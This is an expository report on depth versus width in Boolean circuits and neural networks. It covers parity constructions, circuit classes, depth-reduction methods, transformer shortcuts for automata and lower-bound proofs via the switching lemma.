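# Depth and width in circuits and neural networks: when a shallow network needs exponentially many units to match a deep one

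## What depth, width and size mean

A circuit or a neural network computes a function by passing values through layers of simple units. Depth is the number of layers after the inputs, width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), and size is the total number of units. A small deep network can compute some functions that a shallow network can compute only if it is enormous. A depth separation is a theorem that proves this for a particular function. Complexity theorists have proved depth separations for Boolean circuits since the 1980s. Machine-learning theorists later studied the same question for neural networks, where it bears on how far a wide network can replace a deep one.

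A Boolean circuit is a directed graph without cycles in which every wire carries a bit. The inputs sit at the bottom, each unit (or gate) takes values from below and outputs one bit, and a single unit at the top gives the answer. A feedforward neural network has the same structure with real numbers on the wires. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes the network as alternating between two steps. It forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values plus constants, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Without the nonlinear step, a network of a thousand layers could compute only what a single layer can, because weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums.

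Units come in several types. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common choice in modern networks, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant when that total is positive, and 0 otherwise. An AND of m bits is a threshold gate with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of m. An OR has the same weights and a threshold of 1.

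ReLUs can in turn imitate threshold gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) uses two ReLUs per gate. Let z be the weighted sum minus the threshold, which is an integer if the weights are integers and the inputs are bits. Then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ −1. Replacing every gate of a threshold circuit this way at most doubles the depth and multiplies the width by a constant.

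Authors count depth differently, which causes confusion because several theorems depend on a difference of one layer. In this report, depth is the number of hidden layers plus one for the output, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Inputs and NOT gates do not count toward depth.

### One hidden layer is enough if width is free

A network with one hidden layer can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits. For each input string on which the answer is 1, the hidden layer has an AND gate that outputs 1 on that string alone, with a NOT applied to each bit that should be 0. An OR gate then combines the outputs of the AND gates. This network is a lookup table with up to 2^n entries, which is 1,048,576 for 20 bits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300 bits.

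The counterpart for continuous functions is the universal approximation theorem, which grew out of work by Cybenko, Hornik, and Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken. In the version Zhao gives, the nonlinear function can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous target, any closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the target throughout the region, but the theorem doesn't limit how many units the network needs.

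Consider a target function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant ρ, meaning that its value changes at a rate of at most ρ. About ρ/ε threshold gates are enough to approximate it to within ε. The construction cuts the interval into pieces of length ε/ρ, places a gate at each cut, and weights the gate's output by the change in the target since the previous cut. At any point, the weighted outputs add up to the target's value at the nearest cut to the left, which is within ε of its value at that point. With d input variables, the same method needs a grid of about (ρ/ε)^d cells. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 cells for one variable and 10^20 for twenty.

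Zhao remarks that a theorem requiring exponentially many units can be "mathematically correct and practically uninformative". But a grid is only one way to build the network, and sometimes a bad one. Barron's theorem, which Zhao also covers, shows that if a function's frequency spectrum meets a certain condition, one hidden layer of k units can approximate it with an average squared error of order 1/k, without using a grid. We already know that a shallow network exists, so the remaining question is how many units it needs for a given function.

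### The parity of 20 bits

Parity is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It is the standard example in this field, partly because the number of units needed to compute it varies greatly with the type of unit.

An OR of ANDs needs 2^19 = 524,288 AND terms to compute the parity of 20 bits. Each term has to fix all 20 bits, because flipping a bit it ignored would change the parity without changing the term's value. So each term covers exactly one input string, and the circuit needs one term for each of the strings with odd parity, which are half of the 2^20.

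If the circuit can use two-input XOR gates, each of which computes the parity of two bits, a balanced tree can pair up the bits, then pair up the results, and so on. It uses 19 gates in 5 levels. XOR doesn't have to be a primitive, because "a and not b, or b and not a" computes it in two layers. Replacing each XOR gate this way gives a tree of 57 AND and OR gates in 10 layers.

Threshold gates can compute the parity of 20 bits with a single hidden layer of 20 gates and one output gate, 21 in total. Hidden gate i outputs 1 when at least i of the input bits are 1. If seven bits are 1, gates 1 to 7 output 1 and the rest output 0. The output gate weights the hidden gates alternately by +1 and −1, so the sum in this example is 1. The sum is 1 for any odd count and 0 for any even count, so an output gate with a threshold of 1 outputs 1 only when the count is odd.

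A ReLU network can match that with 20 hidden units. If s is the number of ones in the input, parity equals s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − ….

| Construction | Depth for 20 bits | Units for 20 bits | Units for n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of ANDs | 2 | 524,289 | 2^(n−1) + 1 |
| Tree of two-input XORs | 5 | 19 | n − 1 |
| Threshold gates | 2 | 21 | n + 1 |
| ReLUs | 2 | 21 | n + 1 |

Whether a function needs depth depends on the type of gate. To compute parity, circuits of AND and OR gates need exponentially many gates at any fixed depth, but circuits of threshold gates do not. The units of a neural network are much closer to threshold gates than to AND gates, so a lower bound for AND/OR circuits does not by itself apply to neural networks.

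### AC0, TC0, NC1 and P

Complexity theory sorts problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit handles inputs of one length only, so a circuit class collects families of circuits, one for every n, and in the classes here the size grows no faster than a polynomial in n. AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, in a fixed number of layers. Adding two binary numbers is in AC0. TC0 allows threshold gates, again in a fixed number of layers, and contains multiplication, division and sorting. NC1 goes back to gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow like the logarithm of n. P is the class of problems that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time, with no restriction on depth. (To compare circuits with P, one also requires that a single efficient program can write out the circuit for every n.)

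The classes are nested as AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P. TC0 is contained in NC1 because two-input gates can add n numbers in logarithmic depth, and stacking a fixed number of these addition circuits keeps the depth logarithmic.

Theorists have proved that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because TC0 contains parity and AC0 does not. They have not proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or that NC1 is smaller than P, though most believe both. Nobody has even ruled out that every problem in P has polynomial-size threshold circuits of some fixed depth. Results about the larger classes therefore tend to depend on unproved assumptions. The hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), for example, assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Theorists also conjecture, but have not proved, that P contains inherently serial problems, which no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic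 depth can solve.

AI-generated mathematics from autumn 2026 includes related results but does not settle these questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from October, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no separation of TC0 from NC1 or of NC1 from P. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a superpolynomial lower bound for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not imply the corresponding statement for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker.

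The best recent lower bound for circuits of unrestricted depth, also from November, is modest. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir noticed that a step in an OpenAI proof about matrix multiplication answers a question from the 1970s, and Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation and checked it in the proof language Lean the same day, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026). To decide whether all items in a list are different, circuits of two-input gates need at least on the order of n·(log n)^η gates, where η is some positive number that the proof does not determine. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) reports that earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. Separating TC0 from P would require a superpolynomial bound, though only against circuits of fixed depth.

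### What to check in a depth separation

Two theorems can both promise "exponential savings from depth" and have almost nothing in common. The differences are in the conditions:

- The units. As parity shows, a bound for one type can fail completely for another.
- Limits on the weights. Some lower bounds hold only while the weights stay below a polynomial in n, which leaves room for a small shallow network with huge weights. A bound that permits arbitrary real weights is stronger.
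- Exact computation or average error. The AND of 20 bits is 0 on all but one of its 1,048,576 inputs. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error below one in a million on uniformly random inputs, and it still does not compute AND.
- The distribution of inputs, if the error is an average. Zhao points out that a good fit on average is compatible with bad behaviour wherever the distribution puts almost no weight. A bound under an artificial distribution may also tell us little about natural data.
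- Whether the deep network's depth is fixed or grows with n. A gap between depth 2 and depth 3 is a very different thing from a gap between depth 2 and depth n.

A function that Krishnan and Mossel study illustrates several of these conditions at once. It assigns the square root of the i-th prime to bit i and outputs the product of the numbers whose bits are 1. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 with two units per layer computes it exactly, multiplying in one factor at each layer.

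The lower bound for shallower networks comes from counting paths. On a given input, each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the output is a sum over the paths from input to output whose units are all active, with each path contributing the product of its weights. A network of depth d and width w has on the order of w^d paths. The function has 2^n possible outputs, which are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no output is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Fewer than 2^n path products cannot generate them all, so w^d must be at least of order 2^n. For 100 bits and depth 5, that means a width of roughly 2^20, or about a million.

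The theorem holds for arbitrary real weights, but only when the output must be exact. If the answer is rounded to N bits, a TC0 circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute it by adding the logarithms of the factors and then exponentiating. The separation also depends on the original network's depth growing with n. At depth n/2, half that of the original network, the bound requires a width of only about 4. The theorem therefore separates very deep networks from very shallow ones for exact real outputs, and the paper acknowledges these limits.

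### Flattening is possible, and flattening is expensive

Discussions of depth often confuse an upper bound with a lower bound, though the two need quite different evidence. The upper bound is that a shallow network with exponentially many units can replace any deep one, at least for functions of n bits. A lookup table proves this in a few lines. A lower bound is the claim that, for a particular function and type of unit, no smaller shallow network is enough. Its proof has to rule out every smaller shallow network, including designs nobody has thought of.

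The P versus NP problem is an extreme example of how hard that can be. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural-network weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. Fortnow sees no good approach to it.

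The distinction matters most when arguing that a task needs a deep network because exponentially wide networks cannot be built. That argument holds only if every shallow network for the task must be exponentially wide, and the lookup table doesn't show this. For the parity of 1,000 bits, the table has 2^999 entries, but a network of threshold gates with one hidden layer can compute it with 1,001 units.

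## Constructions that make a deep circuit shallow, and what they cost

A lookup table doesn't use the deep circuit's structure, so it can need 2^n units even for an easy function. Other constructions rearrange the parts of the deep circuit. Each gives an upper bound on the width needed, and this bound is far below 2^n for narrow circuits, tree-shaped circuits and much of arithmetic.

### Checkpoints

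Suppose a circuit has D layers of at most w gates each, and each layer can read only the previous layer and the original inputs. A layer's output, which we call the state, is then at most w bits and is all that later layers receive from the earlier computation.

A circuit of depth D and width w can be flattened by choosing k evenly spaced layers as checkpoints, which cut it into k + 1 segments of about D/(k + 1) layers each. In the original circuit, each segment after the first needs the output of the previous one. The flattened circuit removes this dependency by including a copy of all the segments for each of the 2^(wk) possible lists of states at the checkpoints, which theorists call guessing the states. All the segments run in parallel, and each one after the first starts from the state given in its copy's list. In each copy, an AND gate checks that every segment before the last ends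 in the state listed for the next checkpoint and that the last segment outputs 1. Exactly one list matches what the original circuit does on a given input, so an OR over all the copies gives the right answer. The depth falls to about D/(k + 1) plus two layers, and the size grows by a factor of about 2^(wk).

Parity shows how many gates this can save. A step-by-step circuit for the parity of 100 bits only has to keep track of one bit, the parity so far. If the input is split into 10 blocks of 10 bits, there are 9 checkpoints between blocks and 2^9 = 512 possible lists of checkpoint values. For each list, the circuit has to check that every block has the right parity. An AND of ORs can do this for one block, with one OR gate for each 10-bit pattern it has to exclude. The ANDs for the blocks then merge into the AND for the list. The circuit has three layers, with 10,240 OR gates at the bottom,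 512 AND gates and one output gate. The two-layer OR of ANDs needs 2^99 + 1 gates, or about 6 × 10^29.

Dividing blocks into smaller blocks extends the method to greater depths. The resulting depth-d circuits for parity have size 2^O(n^(1/(d−1))), where O(x) means at most a constant times x. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) notes that this size is optimal for parity and that Lecomte and Ramakrishnan recently achieved it for every function that depends only on the number of ones. Li and Zhong list intermediate states in the same way to compute inverse trace, a function from finite-field arithmetic, with circuits of size 2^O(n^(2/3)) at depth 8 and 2^O(√n·log n) at depth 9.

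The saving also depends on how many inputs each bottom gate can read. Inner product takes two strings of n bits, multiplies them bit by bit and outputs the parity of the products. *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product* (Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues, 2026) gives depth-3 circuits whose bottom gates read at most two inputs each. Their size is (9/5)^n times a polynomial, which matches the known lower bound. For two 100-bit strings, (9/5)^n is about 3 × 10^25, while the block method, with no limit on the bottom gates, needs about 10 million gates.

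Checkpoints help only when wk is smaller than n. If a circuit is as wide as its input, even one checkpoint takes as many units as a lookup table. The construction is therefore useful for long, narrow computations that keep reading the input. If only the first layer can read the inputs, as in a plain feedforward network, it is simpler to replace all the later layers with a lookup table. Those layers compute a function of w bits, so the table has 2^w entries, and the total depth is 3. Both methods need units that output bits. A ReLU outputs a real number, so there is no finite list of states to try unless the network rounds its values.

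### Valiant's depth reduction

Many circuits have no narrow layer where a checkpoint could go. Leslie Valiant showed in *Graph-Theoretic Arguments in Low-Level Complexity* (1977) that cutting individual wires can work instead. His method applies to circuits of two-input gates with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n (logarithms here are to base 2). *Log-depth linear-size ⊆ depth-3 subexponential-size* (Viola and Sundaram, 2009) gives a full proof, and a worked example shows the main steps.

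We start with a circuit that has n = 65,536 inputs, 2n = 131,072 wires and 32 layers. We number the layers from 0 to 31 in binary, which takes five digits, and give each gate its layer's number. The numbers increase along every wire. We then sort the wires into five classes by the leftmost digit in which the numbers at their two ends differ. The two smallest classes together contain at most two fifths of the wires, or 52,428. We delete those wires and erase the two corresponding digits from every gate's number.

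The shortened numbers still increase along every remaining wire, because the digit that decides the comparison is still there and any erased digit to its left was the same at both ends. Only three digits are left, so no path passes through more than 8 gates. Each gate therefore depends on at most 2^8 = 256 inputs and cut wires.

The rest works as it does with checkpoints. For each possible assignment of bits to the cut wires, the new circuit checks every cut wire against the small piece of circuit that feeds it. Each check involves few enough bits to write as an AND of ORs, and a final OR over all the assignments brings the depth to 3. In general the size is 2^O(n/log log n), where log log n comes from the number of binary digits needed to write the original circuit's depth.

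At realistic sizes this saves very little. In the example, the exponent falls from about 65,536 to 52,428. Viola and Sundaram's slightly looser count of the cut wires gives exactly 65,536, which saves nothing. The example is also favourable, because two-input gates need about 2n wires to read all n inputs. For circuits of this kind, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (Golovnev, Kulikov and Williams, 2018) reports that a random function already has a depth-3 circuit of size about 2^(n/2). So for any input that could fit in a computer, Valiant's guarantee is weaker than the bound that holds for almost every function.

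Golovnev and colleagues cite graphs by Schnitger and Klawe for which no choice of wires to cut improves much on Valiant's numbers, and conclude that cutting wires alone cannot usefully flatten circuits of more than logarithmic depth. Their own method also uses what the gates compute. The simplest version finds the first gate that feeds at least two others and considers its outputs 0 and 1 as separate cases. In either case, that gate and two of the gates it feeds become unnecessary. Repeating this turns a circuit of s gates and any depth into an OR of about 2^(s/3) formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. A refined version reaches depth 3 with an OR of about 2^(s/3.9) terms, each an AND of small ORs. This is fewer than 2^n terms only if the original circuit has fewer than 3.9n gates.

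Theorists valued Valiant's reduction mainly as a way to prove lower bounds. If a function has no depth-3 circuit of size 2^O(n/log log n), it has no linear-size circuit of logarithmic depth either. In *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (September 2026), Golovnev and Gurumukhani still described a superlinear bound for logarithmic-depth circuits as a breakthrough to aim for, and proposed an easier way to reach it. The November bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different is such a bound, proved by a different method. The underlying proof concerns networks of tensors, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) includes a Lean proof of the step from those networks to Boolean circuits. Zhou has since derived the bound again, in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), and extended it to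 some versions of the satisfiability problem.

### Formulas are cheaper to flatten

Because a formula is a tree, removing about √n wires is enough to divide a formula of size n into pieces of size about √n. There are 2^O(√n) possible assignments to the removed wires, and a truth table for each piece also has size 2^O(√n). Trying every assignment and checking each piece against its table gives a depth-3 circuit of size 2^O(√n).

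Klawe, Paul, Pippenger and Yannakakis proved in *On Monotone Formulae with Restricted Depth* (1984) that any function with a formula of size n, however deep, has a depth-k formula of size exp O(n^(1/(k−1))). For a formula of size 10,000, ignoring constants, the exponent is 100 at depth 3, about 22 at depth 4 and 10 at depth 5, so each extra layer reduces the exponent by less than the one before.

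The same paper shows that this cannot be improved in general. Its hierarchy theorem concerns monotone formulas, which have no NOT gates. For every k, some functions have a monotone formula of size n and depth k with an AND gate at the output, but every monotone depth-k formula for them with an OR gate at the output has size at least exponential in n^(1/(k−1)). The bound also covers all monotone formulas of depth k − 1, because adding a single-input OR gate at the output turns any of them into a depth-k formula with an OR gate at the output. It doesn't rule out smaller formulas that use NOT gates. Valiant had published an earlier exponential lower bound, for restricted monotone circuits, in 1983.

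### Arithmetic in a fixed number of layers

Threshold circuits can do many long calculations in few layers with polynomially many gates. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, but a threshold circuit can do it in a fixed number of layers. The circuit divides the numbers' binary digits into blocks of 10 columns. Within a block, each number contributes less than 2^10, so the 1,024 contributions add up to less than 2^20. Threshold gates can compare this sum with every value up to 2^20, and alternating weights then extract each of its binary digits, as for parity.

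Each block's sum has at most 20 digits, so it fits within its own block and the next one. The sums of the even-numbered blocks therefore don't overlap and can be placed side by side to form one number, and the sums of the odd-numbered blocks form another. This reduces adding 1,024 numbers to adding two numbers, which is in AC0. If each number has 1,000 bits, the circuit needs about 100 million gates, or roughly 100 for each input bit.

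Other operations build on this one:

- Multiplying two numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, as in the school method.
- To multiply many numbers, the circuit first finds their remainders modulo many small primes. Modulo a prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. Small tables convert remainders to exponents and back, and a weighted sum recovers the product from its remainders.
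- To divide by y, the circuit scales y to lie between 1/2 and 1 and uses the series 1/y = 1 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)² + …. Each term adds about one bit of accuracy. The circuit computes all the powers in parallel and then adds them.

School long division finds one digit at a time, and each digit depends on the remainder left by the previous one. Division doesn't require this dependence, and the series avoids it.

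Circuits that add and multiply numbers rather than bits can also be made shallower, up to a point, with only a polynomial increase in size. By a theorem of Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff, if a circuit of size s computes a polynomial of degree d, another circuit of size polynomial in s computes it at depth O(log d · log s). Reducing the depth to 4 takes a much larger circuit. *Improved bounds for reduction to depth 4 and depth 3* (2013) builds on the theorem to give a depth-4 circuit of size 2^O(√(d·log(ds)·log n)) for a polynomial in n variables.

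### Shortcuts for automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. Processing a million symbols this way takes a million steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one.

A circuit can compute the final state in far fewer layers by working with tables instead of states. Each symbol has a table that gives the next state for every possible current state. Combining the tables of two neighbouring symbols gives a table for the pair, and combining the tables of two neighbouring pairs gives a table for four symbols. After 20 rounds, a single table covers more than a million symbols, and looking up the starting state in it gives the final state.

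Combining tables in pairs also improves on checkpoints for very narrow circuits. A circuit of width 3 has 2^3 = 8 possible states at each layer. With 1,000 layers, placing a checkpoint after every layer but the last would mean trying 2^2,997 lists of states. Combining tables takes about 575,000 AND and OR gates in 20 layers, plus the gates that compute the first tables from the input. The number of gates grows exponentially with the width but only in proportion to the original depth. As *Topology inside NC1* (2026) recounts, Barrington's theorem implies that polynomial-size circuits of constant width solve exactly the problems in NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits of logarithmic depth.

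*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to transformers, the networks behind most language models. For any automaton with Q states and a sequence of length T, the paper constructs a transformer with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width of order Q². A transformer with √T layers that each handle √T symbols, without using the automaton's structure, would need a width exponential in √T.

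Liu and colleagues showed that for a large class of automata, which they call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with T. Their construction splits the automaton into counters that wrap around and resettable memory cells, and one transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. The width can be enormous when there are many states, but it grows only linearly with T. For automata that are not solvable, such as one that tracks the order of five shuffled objects, no constant-depth, polynomial-width construction exists unless TC0 = NC1.

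Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a variety of automata and found that ordinary training led to shortcut solutions. These solutions did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. When the training data showed less of the state sequence, the transformers did worse than recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time. Training the transformers to write out intermediate states led them to the step-by-step solution instead.

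A task doesn't necessarily need a deep network just because a procedure for it takes many steps. A million-step automaton run can be computed in about 20 rounds of combining transition tables, and division can be computed in a fixed number of layers.

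## Proofs for circuits of AND and OR gates

Shallow circuits can do division and simulate automata, though this isn't obvious from the usual step-by-step procedures. To prove that a function has no small shallow circuit, one must show that every such circuit gets some input wrong. Complexity theorists can do this for some functions, for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates at every constant depth, and they know roughly how much each extra layer reduces the number of gates needed.

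### Circuits without NOT gates

Early exponential lower bounds at depth 3 applied only to monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Restricted Monotone Circuits*, Valiant (1983) proved such a bound for detecting a clique, a group of nodes in a graph with an edge between every pair. The circuit has one input bit for each pair of nodes, equal to 1 if an edge joins them. A monotone circuit that is an OR of ANDs of ORs needs 2^Ω(N^ε) gates for graphs with N nodes, where ε is a positive constant and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x.

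In a monotone circuit, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, so the circuit can't compute parity or test for a missing edge. Suppose the output gate is an OR of S subcircuits that together detect cliques of k nodes. For every graph whose only edges form one such clique, at least one subcircuit must output 1, so some subcircuit accepts at least a fraction 1/S of these graphs. If S is small, that subcircuit accepts cliques in many different places, and it can't check that the other edges are absent. It remains to show that the subcircuit also accepts some graph with many edges but no clique of k nodes. With NOT gates, the subcircuit could test for missing edges and reject that graph.

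Monotone bounds later became much stronger. Razborov proved a superpolynomial bound for cliques in 1985 with no limit on depth, and *CLIQUE as an AND of Polynomial-Sized Monotone Constant-Depth Circuits* (2024) gives the current record, N^Ω(k). Razborov also proved a superpolynomial monotone bound for perfect matching, the problem of pairing up all the nodes of a graph along its edges. But ordinary programs solve that problem in polynomial time, so circuits with NOT gates need only polynomially many gates. A monotone lower bound is therefore weak evidence about circuits in general.

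### Parity and the switching lemma

Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, and independently Ajtai, proved the first lower bounds for parity that allowed NOT gates and covered every fixed depth. Both bounds are only slightly superpolynomial. At depth 3, Furst and colleagues obtained n^Ω(log log log n), and for a million input bits the triple logarithm is about 2. Yao proved the first exponential bound in 1985. A year later Håstad raised it to 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) at depth d, which is the best possible for parity up to the constant in the exponent.

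All these proofs remove one layer at a time until they reach depth 2, where parity needs 2^(n−1) + 1 gates. We can assume that a circuit's layers alternate between AND and OR, because two neighbouring layers of the same type merge into one. If the bottom two layers are ANDs of ORs, rewriting each AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs would put the new ORs directly below the ORs of the third layer. The two layers of ORs would then merge, and the circuit would have one layer fewer.

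Rewriting can make a circuit much larger. For example, an AND of 50 ORs, each with two separate inputs, becomes an OR of 2^50 ANDs. Furst and colleagues avoided this by first fixing most of the inputs at random, which simplifies the circuit. This step, called a random restriction, leaves each input free with a small probability p and sets each of the others to 0 or 1 by a coin flip.

Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* proved what is now called the switching lemma, a sharp estimate of how much a random restriction simplifies a depth-two circuit. Suppose each OR in an AND of ORs reads at most t inputs, and a random restriction leaves each variable unset with probability p. For small p, the probability that the resulting function cannot be written as an OR of ANDs with fewer than s inputs each is at most about (5pt)^s. This bound does not depend on the number of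 ORs, and the same result holds with AND and OR exchanged.

Håstad's proof goes through the ORs one by one. If the restriction sets an input of an OR to 1, that OR is constant and drops out. Otherwise, each of its t inputs is free with probability slightly below 2p, so at least one is free with probability at most about 2pt. If none is free, the OR is 0 and so is the whole AND. The function therefore stays undetermined only if each remaining OR has a free input, and every further free input multiplies the probability by another factor of order pt. ORs that drop out contribute no factor, so their number doesn't matter.

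The failure probability has to be this small because one restriction must work for every gate at once. Furst and colleagues could only show that it was polynomially small, so their argument failed for circuits much larger than polynomial size.

### A depth-3 circuit for a million bits

Beame's lecture notes *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits* (2008) give a version of the proof with explicit constants. It uses decision trees, which read input bits one at a time and choose each bit according to the previous answers. A function whose decision tree never reads more than s bits is easy to write both as an OR of ANDs and as an AND of ORs, where each inner gate has at most s inputs. Each path that ends in 1 gives one of the ANDs, and each path that ends in 0 gives one of the ORs.

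Suppose that a depth-3 circuit with 2^58 gates computed the parity of 1,000,000 bits. Beame's argument leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Fix all but 58,823 inputs at random. A bottom gate with many inputs almost certainly becomes constant, because a single 1 decides an OR and a single 0 decides an AND. For any given bottom gate, the chance that it still needs a decision tree reading 58 bits or more is below 2^−58. There are fewer than 2^58 bottom gates, so some choice of fixed inputs works for all of them.
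2. Rewrite the bottom gates. Below a second-layer OR, write each one as an OR of ANDs, and below a second-layer AND, as an AND of ORs. Then merge the neighbouring layers of the same type. Every second-layer gate now combines small gates with at most 57 inputs each.
3. Fix all but 59 of the remaining inputs. By the switching lemma, some choice leaves every second-layer gate with a decision tree that reads at most 57 bits.
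4. Rewrite and merge again. If the output gate is an OR, the whole circuit is now an OR of ANDs with at most 57 inputs each. Setting the inputs of one AND so that it outputs 1 makes the circuit constant, although at least two inputs are still free.

Parity never becomes constant in this way, because fixing some of its inputs leaves the parity of the free inputs or its negation, and both depend on every free input. So the circuit doesn't compute parity. If the output gate is an AND, the same argument works with 0 and 1 exchanged.

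For a deeper circuit with S gates, each additional layer requires another restriction, which divides the number of free inputs by about 17·log S. The argument works if n is larger than (17·log S)^(d−1). A depth-d circuit for parity therefore needs at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/17) gates.

### What each layer saves

The construction that matches this bound computes parity in blocks, as in the checkpoint example for 100 bits, but with more rounds. At depth 7, a circuit for a million bits computes the parity of each group of ten bits, then of each group of ten results, and so on for six rounds. Each ten-bit parity is either an OR of 512 ANDs or an AND of 512 ORs. Alternating the two forms between rounds puts layers of the same type next to each other, and merging them reduces 12 layers to 7. The circuit computes both each intermediate parity and its negation, and has about 114 million gates in all.

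For 1,000,000 bits, the construction and Beame's lower bound compare as follows:

| Depth | n^(1/(d−1)) | Gates in the block construction | Beame's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10^304 | about 5 × 10^17 |
| 4 | 100 | about 10^34 | 59 |
| 7 | 10 | about 10^8 | 2 |

Theorists call these bounds tight because the exponents differ only by a constant factor of about 17. For a million input bits, however, that constant determines whether the lower bound is informative. At depth 7, Beame's bound excludes almost nothing, and the exponent of 10 describes only the construction. At depth 3, *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) cites a sharper result for parity, a tight lower bound of order n^(1/4)·2^√n, so the true exponent is about 1,000.

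If the size may grow only polynomially, the depth needed for parity is of order log n/log log n. This depth grows so slowly that, even with AND and OR gates, a few more layers remove most of the extra gates a shallow circuit needs for inputs of any practical size.

Small shallow circuits can't approximate parity either. In *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, Håstad (2012) bounded the difference between the fractions of inputs on which a circuit agrees and disagrees with parity. For a depth-d circuit of size S with n input bits, the difference is at most 2^(−Ω(n/(log S)^(d−1))). With a million input bits, depth 3 and a billion gates, the bound is about 2^−1,100, ignoring constants, so the circuit can do barely better than one that always outputs 0, which is right on half the inputs.

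### Functions harder than parity

The parity bound is tight, so proving a stronger bound requires a different function. Majority, which is 1 when more than half the input bits are 1, was long the natural candidate. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) ruled it out by giving circuits for majority whose size matches the growth rate for parity.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a function in P that exceeds this rate. For every constant A, circuits of the form OR of ANDs of ORs need more than 2^(A√n) gates to compute it once n is large enough. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists a Lean proof. Chukhin soon obtained a larger bound that holds at every fixed depth. Li and Zhong then improved it to 2^Ω((n·log n)^(1/(d−1))) for three functions, including inverse trace. For a million bits at depth 3, this raises the exponent from √n = 1,000 to about 4,500, ignoring constants.

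Their proof uses a milder restriction, which leaves about log n times as many inputs free. The second-layer gates then become ANDs of ORs, with each OR reading about log n inputs, rather than shallow decision trees. Li and Zhong show that inverse trace has almost no correlation with any function of this form. The same isn't true of parity, because an AND of such ORs can check that every block of log n bits has even parity, and whenever it outputs 1, the parity of the whole input is 0.

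Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, proved a limit on such methods. Some lower-bound proofs, including those based on the switching lemma, yield a test that distinguishes easy functions from random ones, and a small AND/OR circuit of constant depth can run this test on a function's full table of values. The paper uses the switching lemma itself to construct easy functions that no such test can distinguish from random ones. Therefore, no proof of this kind can give a bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))) at depth d, when d ≥ 7. This limit is larger than the known bounds, but at large depths it is far below 2^n.

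### Sipser functions

Parity has no polynomial-size AND/OR circuit at any fixed depth, so it can't be an example of a function that has a small circuit at depth d but not at depth d − 1. Sipser introduced such functions in 1983. A Sipser function of depth d is a tree of alternating AND and OR gates in which each input appears once and each gate has about n^(1/d) inputs.

For a million bits and depth 3, one such function is an OR of 100 ANDs, each of which combines 100 ORs of 100 inputs. This circuit has 10,101 gates. Computing the same function with an OR of ANDs requires a separate AND for every minimal set of inputs that makes the output 1 when they are all 1. There are 100 ways to choose a second-layer AND and 100^100 ways to choose one input from each of its ORs, so 10^202 ANDs are needed. An AND of ORs still needs 10^200 ORs. Removing one layer therefore raises the size from about ten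 thousand gates to at least 10^200, even if NOT gates are available.

At greater depths, the proof has to remove layers one at a time, and an ordinary random restriction doesn't work. Each bottom OR in the example has 100 inputs, so the restriction almost certainly sets at least one of them to 1. The whole function then becomes constant, along with the circuit that is supposed to compute it.

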